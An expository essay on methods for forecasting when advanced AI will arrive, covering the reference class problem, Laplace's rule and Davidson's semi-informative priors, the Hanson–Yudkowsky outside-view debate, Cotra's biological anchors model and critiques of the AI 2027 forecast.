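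The first three outbreaks all happened before Britain published its 2017 risk register. They suggest that authorities' ability to contain a virus depends partly on how fast it spreads and whether it spreads before symptoms appear, and that a worst case for a new coronavirus should include spread before symptoms. A modeller can't tell from three outbreaks how much each factor matters, because the slower diseases were also the ones that spread after symptoms. Separating the two factors would take more cases or direct evidence about how the infection works.

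The test can also fail if a modeller lists only the differences that suit a conclusion she has already reached. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence would count against the analogy. Neustadt and May describe how Russell Alexander, a member of the 1976 advisory panel, asked what new information would persuade his colleagues to store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but the panel never settled on an answer. A virus that spread like the 1918 one should have caused outbreaks beyond Fort Dix within months. None had appeared by July, three months before the vaccinations began.

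## Which past cases should count as comparable?

A forecaster who takes the outside view relies on many past cases instead of one analogy, but she still has to choose the cases. For example, a builder planning a hospital could estimate how long it will take by looking at every building in the country, only hospitals, or only the hospitals his own firm has built, and his estimate may differ depending on which he chooses.

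Philosophers call the choice of comparable cases the reference class problem. John Venn illustrated it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) with invented statistics. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statements can be true, but a doctor couldn't decide from them whether to send an English person with tuberculosis there. Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help Venn's doctor, who has statistics for each group but none for English people with tuberculosis.

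Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that the reference class problem affects every major account of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency, except accounts that give no guidance about which probabilities to hold. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. For example, a bank with a million borrowers can check which groupings predicted defaults best, but nobody can run that check on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would happen only once.

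### Why not use the narrowest class?

Cases in a narrow class are more relevant, but there are usually fewer of them. Suppose a planner wants to know the expected cost overrun for an undersea rail tunnel. She has records of four such tunnels and of 400 rail projects of all kinds. Overruns in both classes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the true average is 10 points lower for rail projects in general than for undersea tunnels.

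As with averaged forecasts, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of cases. The bias is zero for the tunnels and 10 points for the broad class. The typical error is 15 points with the four tunnels and about 10 with the 400 projects, so the broad class is better despite its bias. The narrow class would be better with nine or more tunnels, or with only four if the two classes' averages differed by 20 points.

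However, this calculation requires the difference between the averages, which the planner could measure well only with records of many tunnels. In practice she has to judge how relevant each class is, and she may favour the class that gives the answer she expects.

### Counting the years without AGI

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of past cases can matter. The rule estimates the chance of success from a run of trials, assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first trial. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1).

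Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If none of the 70 years since then has produced AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance that one of the next ten will. Another forecaster might start in 2012, when many researchers adopted the approach behind today's systems after a neural network won an image-recognition contest. With only 14 failures to count, she gets 10/25, or 40%. The two forecasters can agree on the history but disagree about whether a failure in 1975 is evidence about 2030.

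In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considers an extreme sceptic's argument that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, that makes about 7,000 failures, and Laplace's rule gives a 0.1% chance of success in the next decade. But Davidson points out that technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rises to 3% to 5%.

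Davidson mainly objects that the rule starts from an absurd position. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, falling to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if each lasts a month. But the unit hardly matters after a long run of failures. Counting 840 failed months instead of 70 failed years raises the chance for the next decade only from 12.3% to 12.5%.

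### What semi-informative priors add

Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a much lower chance, 1/N, based on other difficult projects. In the main version of his model, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures, and the chance of success within the next k years is k/(N + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2.

Davidson's central choice for N is 300. For the decade from 2026, that gives a 2.6% chance of success if the forecaster counts failures from 1956 and 3.1% if she counts from 2012. The starting date hardly matters because someone who never expected quick success learns little from a few decades of failure.

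The reference class problem returns in the choice of N. Davidson considered four classes, and the table applies his formula to 70 failed years.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance in the decade from 2026 | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.3% to 8% | Most informative |
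| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 5% | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 6%, or below 3% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4% | Least informative |

Of the reference classes Davidson considers, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. For the class he considers most relevant, he lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, and he can adjust for them only by judgement.

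Seventy years of failure can count strongly against some starting assumptions. If a forecaster starts with a 1 in N chance of success in the first year and updates after each failure, the chance of 70 failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N + 69). That is 1.4% under Laplace's rule, where N is 2, 41% if N is 50 and 81% if N is 300. The record is therefore strong evidence against Laplace's starting point, but it is only about twice as likely if N is 300 as if N is 50, so a forecaster who prefers either number can keep it.

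The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also tried defining trials by growth in researcher-years or computing power instead of by calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so these definitions put many more trials in the near future. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, and other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

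These figures are starting points for a forecast. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who hears each year how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived, but nothing about what AI systems can do. A forecaster who has that information should update the figures, and AI's improvement since 2021 could justify a large change.

A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains the method, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning in AI research. Davidson answers this kind of criticism by saying that the trials needn't be real, because the formula only spreads probability over the amount of effort AGI might require. He also tried a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, this model's chance of success in the next trial was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

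### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed for two decades about whether such classes are useful. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because the method needs past cases that are almost interchangeable. Hanson thought looser comparisons could still help. He suggested collecting predictions of events that forecasters had called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what that class would show. He added that nobody had a ready-made list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the cases that suited their thesis.

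Hanson argues for outside views partly on psychological grounds. Another message in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* quotes Kahneman and Lovallo's claim that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both methods with equal skill. In 2008 Hanson added that people like inside views because they get to show off what they know, and that they usually justify taking an inside view by explaining why the present case is an exception.

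Yudkowsky replied in a 2010 post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He described three classes that people had used to forecast the effects of self-improving AI:

- One commenter put it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. That implies nothing will happen.
- Hanson put it with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. That implies much faster economic growth.
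- Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would put it with the origin of life and the start of human design. That implies that any forecast based on past trends will be far too cautious.

Each reference class supports what the person who proposed it already believed, and Yudkowsky called the resulting argument "reference class tennis". He preferred to reason about causes, though he expected this to produce only weak and vague predictions.

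Yudkowsky argues that an outside view is reliable when the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. If a student planned to finish three assignments about ten days early but finished each only a day or two early, the fourth will probably turn out the same way. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. A handful of events as different as farming and the first animal brains supports only an analogy. But the more the past cases differ from each other, the more easily a new case passes his test, so the forecaster also has to check that the past outcomes were similar enough to be informative.

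Hanson replied in the comments that he had given many other arguments about AI and had never tried to end the discussion. He sees inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, along which people use more or less familiar abstractions. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and he wanted to know how well earlier forecasts based on them had turned out.

Both criticisms are sound. If ten reference classes give estimates that differ only by chance, an advocate who picks the most favourable one shifts the answer by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, just as a planner does by choosing the best-looking of ten projects. But someone who picks from ten causal stories can bias the answer in the same way, and Yudkowsky offered no track record showing that causal reasoning works better on such questions.

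### Should forecasters stop saying "outside view"?

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using instead. He had heard the term used for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. The experiments that made the outside view respectable tested forecasts based on reference classes, and Kokotajlo thought the other methods were gaining credibility from tests of a different method.

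Some readers disagreed. One had rarely seen this confusion and thought most intellectuals still paid too little attention to outside views. He suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" to remind people that there are several. Another argued that even a person's own past years are only arguably comparable with the next one, so forecasts about homework and AI differ only in degree. Yudkowsky expected people to relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting".

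Under Kokotajlo's proposal, people can still choose a convenient reference class, but weak arguments are easier to spot, because "this sounds like science fiction" is less impressive than "on the outside view, this is unlikely".

### Is AI like electricity or like farming?

The choice of comparable past cases also affects forecasts of AI's economic impact. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says the underlying question is whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that it is, and they count even electricity and the internet as normal. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

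The argument for comparing AI with electricity depends on how slowly people put inventions to use. Manufacturers could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but early adopters often just replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given machines their own motors and rearranged factories around the flow of work. If AI follows this pattern, even a very capable system will have a limited economic effect until firms reorganise.

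Hanson compares AI with the beginnings of farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people were hunter-gatherers. After farming began, it doubled about every 900 years, and after the Industrial Revolution economic output doubled about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster in the first transition and 60 times faster in the second. He expects a similar jump to cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, although dividing 15 years by these factors gives three weeks to three months.

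Two transitions are too few to show how much such jumps vary, so they are weak evidence about the size of the next one. Even on the generous assumption that the logarithms of all such jumps follow one normal curve, the past factors of 250 and 60 give an 80% range of about 3 to 5,500. The economy would then double between once every five and a half years and once a day. The timing is no clearer. Hanson notes that the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which would make a new transition overdue. But if he uses the 16 doublings of animal brain size before humans appeared, he gets a date around 2075.

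The class that contains electricity is small too, and people include a technology in it only after it has succeeded. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a technology can have gradual effects without resembling earlier ones, and adds that AI's effects may be gradual only at first.

Hanson's view is consistent with the history of electricity. He notes that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change, and he argues that most innovations happen within an era without changing its growth rate. He expects AI to be different because the economy's lasting shortage is of human time and attention. In rich countries, about two thirds of income goes directly to wages. If machines could do nearly all mental work, firms could make new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children.

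The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can remove the delays that slowed the spread of electricity. *AI: A Normal Technology?* describes a normal technology as one whose spread is limited by many frictions. Many of these arise because people have to redesign jobs, test products and approve changes. Electricity would be a poor precedent if AI systems could do that work too, but a good one, however capable AI becomes, if people keep doing the work because the law requires them to or because they don't trust AI.

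### What would favour each class?

The two comparisons imply different answers to several measurable questions. The entries below are inferences from each side's argument, except Hanson's forecasts of annual doubling and a fall in labour's share of income.

| Measure | AI resembles electricity | AI resembles the start of farming or industry |
|---|---|---|
| World economic growth | Rises modestly, then levels off | Keeps accelerating, with output doubling annually within about three years of a clear break |
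| Delay between a new capability and its wide use | Stays long, because firms have to reorganise | Shrinks as AI does more of the reorganising |
| Labour's share of income | Stays fairly stable | Falls until labour no longer earns most income |

Modest productivity gains from AI would fit electricity and a new growth era about equally well, since both classes allow for a gradual start. They would also fit an intermediate class of inventions that make research cheaper, such as the microscope, which can raise growth for a long time without multiplying it sixtyfold. The March 2026 update of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* interprets revised US data as showing signs of gains from AI, but warns that this isn't the final word. If that interpretation is right, it counts against the view that AI has no economic effect.

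The performance of a new model is weak evidence about whether AI is comparable to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. Their thesis is mainly about how fast people put AI to use, so a new model's performance would neither confirm nor refute it. But they need to say how fast adoption would have to be to count against the comparison with electricity, because if both slow and rapid adoption count as normal, no observation could.

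Rapid growth would be much stronger evidence about which class is right than its absence would be. Suppose a forecaster gives the farming-and-industry class a 10% chance of being right. She expects a 20% chance of two successive years of world growth above 10% by 2036 if that class is right, and a 0.1% chance if AI resembles electricity. Seeing those two years of growth should raise her 10% to about 96%, while reaching 2036 without them should lower it only to 8%. Delays in adoption could provide evidence sooner, because researchers can measure them for each new capability without waiting for world output to change.

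## What do models of AI arrival dates show about biased assumptions?

A forecaster who distrusts every reference class for AI can instead estimate what building it would require. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned that many of her inputs were uncertain. Her median date was about 2050, but many forecasters now expect such systems decades sooner. They disagree about whether her date was so late because of a wrong number, a flawed method or social pressure.

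### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train a transformative system with the computation a developer can afford. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The question has no single answer, so she used six, which she called biological anchors. The table gives the medians and weights from *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

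| Anchor | Computation needed with 2020 methods (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
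| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to determine whether a change has made a system better or worse. Learning to predict the next word has a short horizon, while learning to run a company might have a horizon of months or years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

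Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. These three trends determine the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training methods.

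Combining the two sides gave about an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### One study of image recognition

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. They measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best system of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the trend across all six implied that the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

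She started from this figure but assumed slower progress. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a well-defined image test, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

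Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's assumption with a later estimate from Epoch AI. Cotra assumed that algorithms improved by about 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3x. The image study implied 1.7x. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment from 1.7x to 1.3x accounts for just under a third of the difference between her figure and Epoch AI's, and the study accounts for the rest. She moved away from the anchor in the wrong direction, which isn't typical of anchoring.

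Alexander explains that the study was a poor guide because matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, because researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains on easy ones. Cotra's argument for slower progress was reasonable, but she gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would be faster at the frontier, where more remained to be discovered.

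Epoch AI's estimate of 3x is also uncertain. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that such estimates are too low if developers with better algorithms also tend to use more computation, and too high if they tend to use less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds that many known improvements are small. It attributes a gain of two or three times to one important design change, and less than 1.5 times to five others combined. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a rate twenty times Epoch AI's. That figure measures the fall in the training computation needed to match an earlier system, and readers objected that newer systems may need less training because they use more computation each time they answer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name,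 because some of the gains come from better data.

### How much too slow was the assumed growth?

Secondary accounts disagree about how fast Cotra assumed effective compute would grow. Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a related model in 2023, expected it to grow by 3.6x a year, but that it actually grew by 10.7x. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but Crox gives 2.5x for Davidson's original settings and about 12x for the later estimate.

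Cotra's inputs can explain most of the difference between 3.6x and 2.5x, because she expected faster growth before 2025 than after it. From 2025, her trends in spending, prices and algorithms together make effective compute grow by 2.3x to 2.6x a year, which fits the lower figure. She thought a $20 million training run was likely by the end of 2020, and spending would have to grow by 2.2x a year to reach $1 billion five years later. With her rates for prices and algorithms, effective compute would have grown by 3.5x to 4.1x a year over that period, which fits the higher figure.

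The table shows what each rate implies for an increase of twelve powers of ten. This is roughly the distance from GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, to the middle of Cotra's anchors.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |
| 12x | 11 | 2031 |

If growth is 3.6x until 2025 and 2.5x afterwards, the arrival date is 2048, close to Cotra's median. These calculations are rough because no rate in the table can continue indefinitely. Spending that more than doubles every year would soon exceed what any company could raise. But the difference between the slow and fast rates could account for most of the change in forecasts since 2020.

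### Was a single parameter to blame?

Alexander concludes that one bad estimate, of algorithmic progress, ruined a model that was otherwise impressively accurate. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, which was a smaller error in the same direction as the one on algorithmic progress.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If Cotra's total growth was 3.6x, correcting only algorithmic progress, from 1.3x to 3x, raises the total to 8.3x and shortens the wait from 22 years to 13. If her total was 2.5x, the same correction raises it to 5.8x and shortens the wait from 30 years to 16. Her assumption that spending would grow more slowly after 2025 accounts for much of the remaining gap.

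This explanation is complicated by Cotra's limit on how much algorithms could ever improve, which resembles the cost floors in solar forecasts. For her most heavily weighted anchor, the medium-horizon network, the limit was a factor of a thousand. Algorithms would reach it in 20 years at her rate and in just over six years at 3x a year. With her other inputs, a developer can afford that anchor's median requirement in about 2043 at either rate, because algorithms have already reached the limit by then. Correcting the growth rate would hardly have moved that date unless she had also raised the limit.

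Alexander's other evidence is that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 when Epoch AI's numbers replace the original ones. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* extends Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up its own development. In the model, algorithms and chips improve faster as AI takes over more research tasks. AI's ability is measured by the share of mental work it can readily do, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. With its original numbers, the model put the automation of nearly all work in the early 2040s.

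Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Using Epoch AI's growth figures moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³² moved it to 2032 by itself. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average across several scenarios was about 2030. The second change had the larger effect but rests on weaker evidence, because it depends on his judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He acknowledged that this figure was hard to ground in evidence and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

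Cotra's model was also overconfident, which would have mattered even if her central estimates had been good. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who objected in 2022 that the model used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and the rate of price decline. If Cotra had considered 1.3x, 1.7x and 3x equally likely for algorithmic progress, and kept the rest of the 3.6x total unchanged, the wait would have been 22, 18 or 13 years. Readers would then have seen how much depended on the number she had studied least, provided she also treated the limit on algorithms as uncertain.

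### Was the method flawed?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to the amount a computer would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made the comparison in 1988, when he used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover new methods well before 2050 if existing ones would take that long, and a model that extends current trends would not account for such a discovery.

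The anchor based on evolution is the easiest to criticise. Cotra assumed that there were about 10²¹ creatures with neurons at any time, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. It isn't obvious why the number of worms should affect when advanced AI arrives. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed an early draft, mainly criticised the report's "ecumenical" approach to rival hypotheses in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*.

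Alexander replies that the anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel and the model gives almost the same date with only the most plausible one. He concedes that this may have been luck. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that if a procedure assigns 10% to an absurd estimate, there is no reason to trust the other 90%. This is a fair criticism of the averaging, but if the anchors are no guide to the computation needed, the date could be later than Cotra's as easily as earlier.

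It is harder to judge whether the new methods Yudkowsky expected have arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting systems use more computation while answering a question, which Cotra's model doesn't measure. Yudkowsky's defenders say this is the kind of change he predicted. Alexander considers it too small to count, because progress still depends mainly on training computation and has followed fairly smooth trends. Yudkowsky was right to expect that forecasts of 2050 would look too late, but the main reason so far has been faster progress within the existing approach. The outcome therefore supports his conclusion more than his criticism of the anchors, although his argument also allowed for that possibility.

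### Did social pressure influence the date?

Some critics suspect that Cotra's conclusion preceded her analysis. They think a forecast of 2030 would have seemed outlandish in 2020, so if a better estimate of algorithmic progress had produced one, she would have found reasons to change other inputs. They suggest that she, like most people, looked harder for mistakes when an answer seemed strange, and they don't accuse her of dishonesty.

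Cotra's model left room for social pressure to influence the forecast through its inputs. Kokotajlo recalls that he went through the spreadsheet at the time, replaced each parameter with the value he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions, though he accepts that people often fit models to what they already believe. His result shows that the model's structure didn't force a date of 2050, but not whose inputs social pressure had influenced, since Kokotajlo had colleagues and expectations too.

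It is also unclear whether Cotra revised her forecast because of good arguments or social influence. In August 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations, not to events. Her account is consistent with either explanation, since both good arguments and social influence reach people through conversation. Critics point out that she moved in the same direction as opinion around her, but she published the revision months before the release of ChatGPT, which changed opinion far more.

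The strongest evidence against the critics is that Cotra had little choice about the input that mattered most, the rate of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown's was the only suitable study she knew of, and its rate would have been much too slow even without her adjustment. She also told readers that this was her least-studied component and that they might want to change it, which she would have been unlikely to do if she were protecting a conclusion. Social pressure may have affected the adjustment or how much she checked it, but it isn't needed to explain most of the error.

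A forecaster can also build a model and then discount its result. In *Updating my AI timelines*, one forecaster recounts that he had built a model that forecast human-level language models by 2030, but believed some problems would delay them past that date. After using ChatGPT, he decided he should perhaps have trusted the model.

### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

Later modellers have faced the opposite criticism, that their assumptions put AI's arrival too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. One of its supporting models estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. The model extended the trend in METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete.

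In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a detailed critique. He mainly criticised a curve that the modellers had weighted heavily, in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total approaches 10D months as n grows, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length at a fixed date.

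With the accelerating curve, the starting point has little effect on the forecast. Suppose AI can do 15-minute tasks now, the first doubling takes four and a half months, and a superhuman coder must handle tasks of about 170 hours, roughly a working month. Reaching that level takes 42 months with steady doubling and 28 with the accelerating curve. If AI can instead manage only tasks of about one second, a thousandth as long, steady doubling takes 87 months and the accelerating curve takes 39. Under the accelerating curve, a thousandfold reduction in what AI can do today therefore delays the forecast date by only 11 months, so the assumed acceleration largely determines the date.

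titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier results badly when extended backwards. METR had measured only about a dozen leading systems by then, and a modeller with several adjustable parameters can fit many different curves to so few points. The curves agree about the past and disagree by years about the future, so the choice between them depends mostly on the modeller's judgement.

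Lifland replied that some acceleration was likely. A system that can do a six-month project probably needs few new skills to do a one-year project, and a system that could do everything people do would have no limit on task length. Task length would therefore have to grow faster than any steady exponential at some point. This is a good argument that acceleration will happen eventually, but it doesn't establish that it had begun by 2025 or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. Lifland accepted several of titotal's other criticisms, including one about how the model treated the speed-up that AI tools had already given researchers, and revised the model.

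At the end of 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their old one had. They attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. They are among the few forecasters who have published their code, paid critics for finding errors and reported that their dates moved as a result. But the old forecast was only two or three years ahead, so a three-year change from revising assumptions also shows how little the data had constrained the date.

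Early in 2026, the forecasters graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. If that pace continued, the events the scenario placed in late 2027 would happen in the spring of 2029. The forecasters were grading their own work, and they had to decide how to combine very different measures. The grade also covers only this scenario, not their full range of dates, which extended well beyond 2027.

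The data since then don't settle the dispute about the curve. Alexander notes that METR's trend became steeper around 2024. A single shift to a faster steady rate would look much like the start of continuous acceleration, and telling the two apart would take several more doublings.

### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

People who hope that advanced AI will cure ageing have a reason to want it before they die. According to a popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, forecasters therefore predict that such technologies will arrive just before the end of their own expected lives. If so, a 30-year-old forecaster should give a date much further away than a 60-year-old would.

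Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before they die. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), they compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 with the forecasters' life expectancies, and found no sign that the dates clustered just before death. This is good evidence against the strict version of the theory, but weaker evidence against the general suspicion that people want to live to see AI, because anyone under about 60 who predicts AI in 20 years expects to be alive for it. The predictions were also ones people had chosen to publish, which may not represent what researchers believed.

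Armstrong and Sotala instead found that more than a third of the forecasters predicted AI would arrive in about 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing. That range is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to attract interest but far enough away that she may have retired before anyone can check her prediction.

But forecasts that keep putting AI the same number of years away aren't necessarily biased. Suppose AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, regardless of how long people have already waited. The median wait is then always 20 years, and an honest forecaster who knows the yearly chance will say "twenty years" every year until AI arrives. If she is unsure of the chance, her forecast should lengthen with each year that passes without AI, as Laplace-style estimates do. It can reasonably stay at 20 years for decades only if signs of progress keep offsetting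 the evidence from the years without AI.

### Does past hype justify later dates now?

Early AI researchers made some famously bad predictions. In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Many people conclude from such predictions that AI forecasts are usually too early, and that readers should add years to any new one.

In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that the hype about human-level AI was mostly confined to the years from 1956 to about 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate it. The hype wasn't universal even then, since most of the 67 computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in 1972 expected human-level machines to take at least twenty years. After 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a near prospect, partly because they had learned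 from earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about selling programs for narrow business tasks.

The history of premature AI predictions therefore supports a smaller correction than people often assume. Simon and his colleagues knew one another and shared the same ideas, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to many. If later experts have already made their forecasts later because of that mistake, a reader who adds more years corrects for it twice. In the more recent errors about AI benchmarks, forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred.

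A model's method matters more than its field's reputation. Simon extrapolated from a few successful programs without a measured trend in computation. Cotra had such a trend, and her date now looks too late. Neither case justifies adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from a model like *AI 2027*'s, which depends on how quickly a particular curve bends.

### Which parts of these forecasts can be scored?

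Researchers can already compare many of the models' inputs with what has happened. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar put superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model.

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
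| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the computation needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years, for image recognition |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

Changing only these inputs delayed the median by 40 years, and slower growth in spending was the biggest cause. Epoch AI estimates that by 2023 the superforecasters' figure for the cost of training runs was already too low, and computation was cheaper than they or Cotra had forecast. Cotra's $1 billion was still more than ten times the estimated cost of any run by then, and in 2022 she had said it looked less likely. The comparisons aren't exact, partly because the superforecasters predicted retail prices while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

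Predicting the inputs well doesn't validate the rest of the model. Nobody can yet measure how much computation a transformative system needs or test whether computation is the main obstacle. Hadshar reports that Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly, so they probably rejected the model's structure. They also gave a 3% chance by 2100 to rapid economic growth that met the same definition. Their two answers are inconsistent, because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

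No one can score a forecast of the arrival date until such a system arrives or the forecast date passes. When Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what forecasters believe in 2026, and those forecasters could share a bias. People may also disagree about when the event has happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded experts' forecasts of 32 much narrower AI milestones, calls dating such achievements hard and subjective. Forecasts also depend on how the event is defined. The superforecasters who gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 gave artificial general intelligence 13%.

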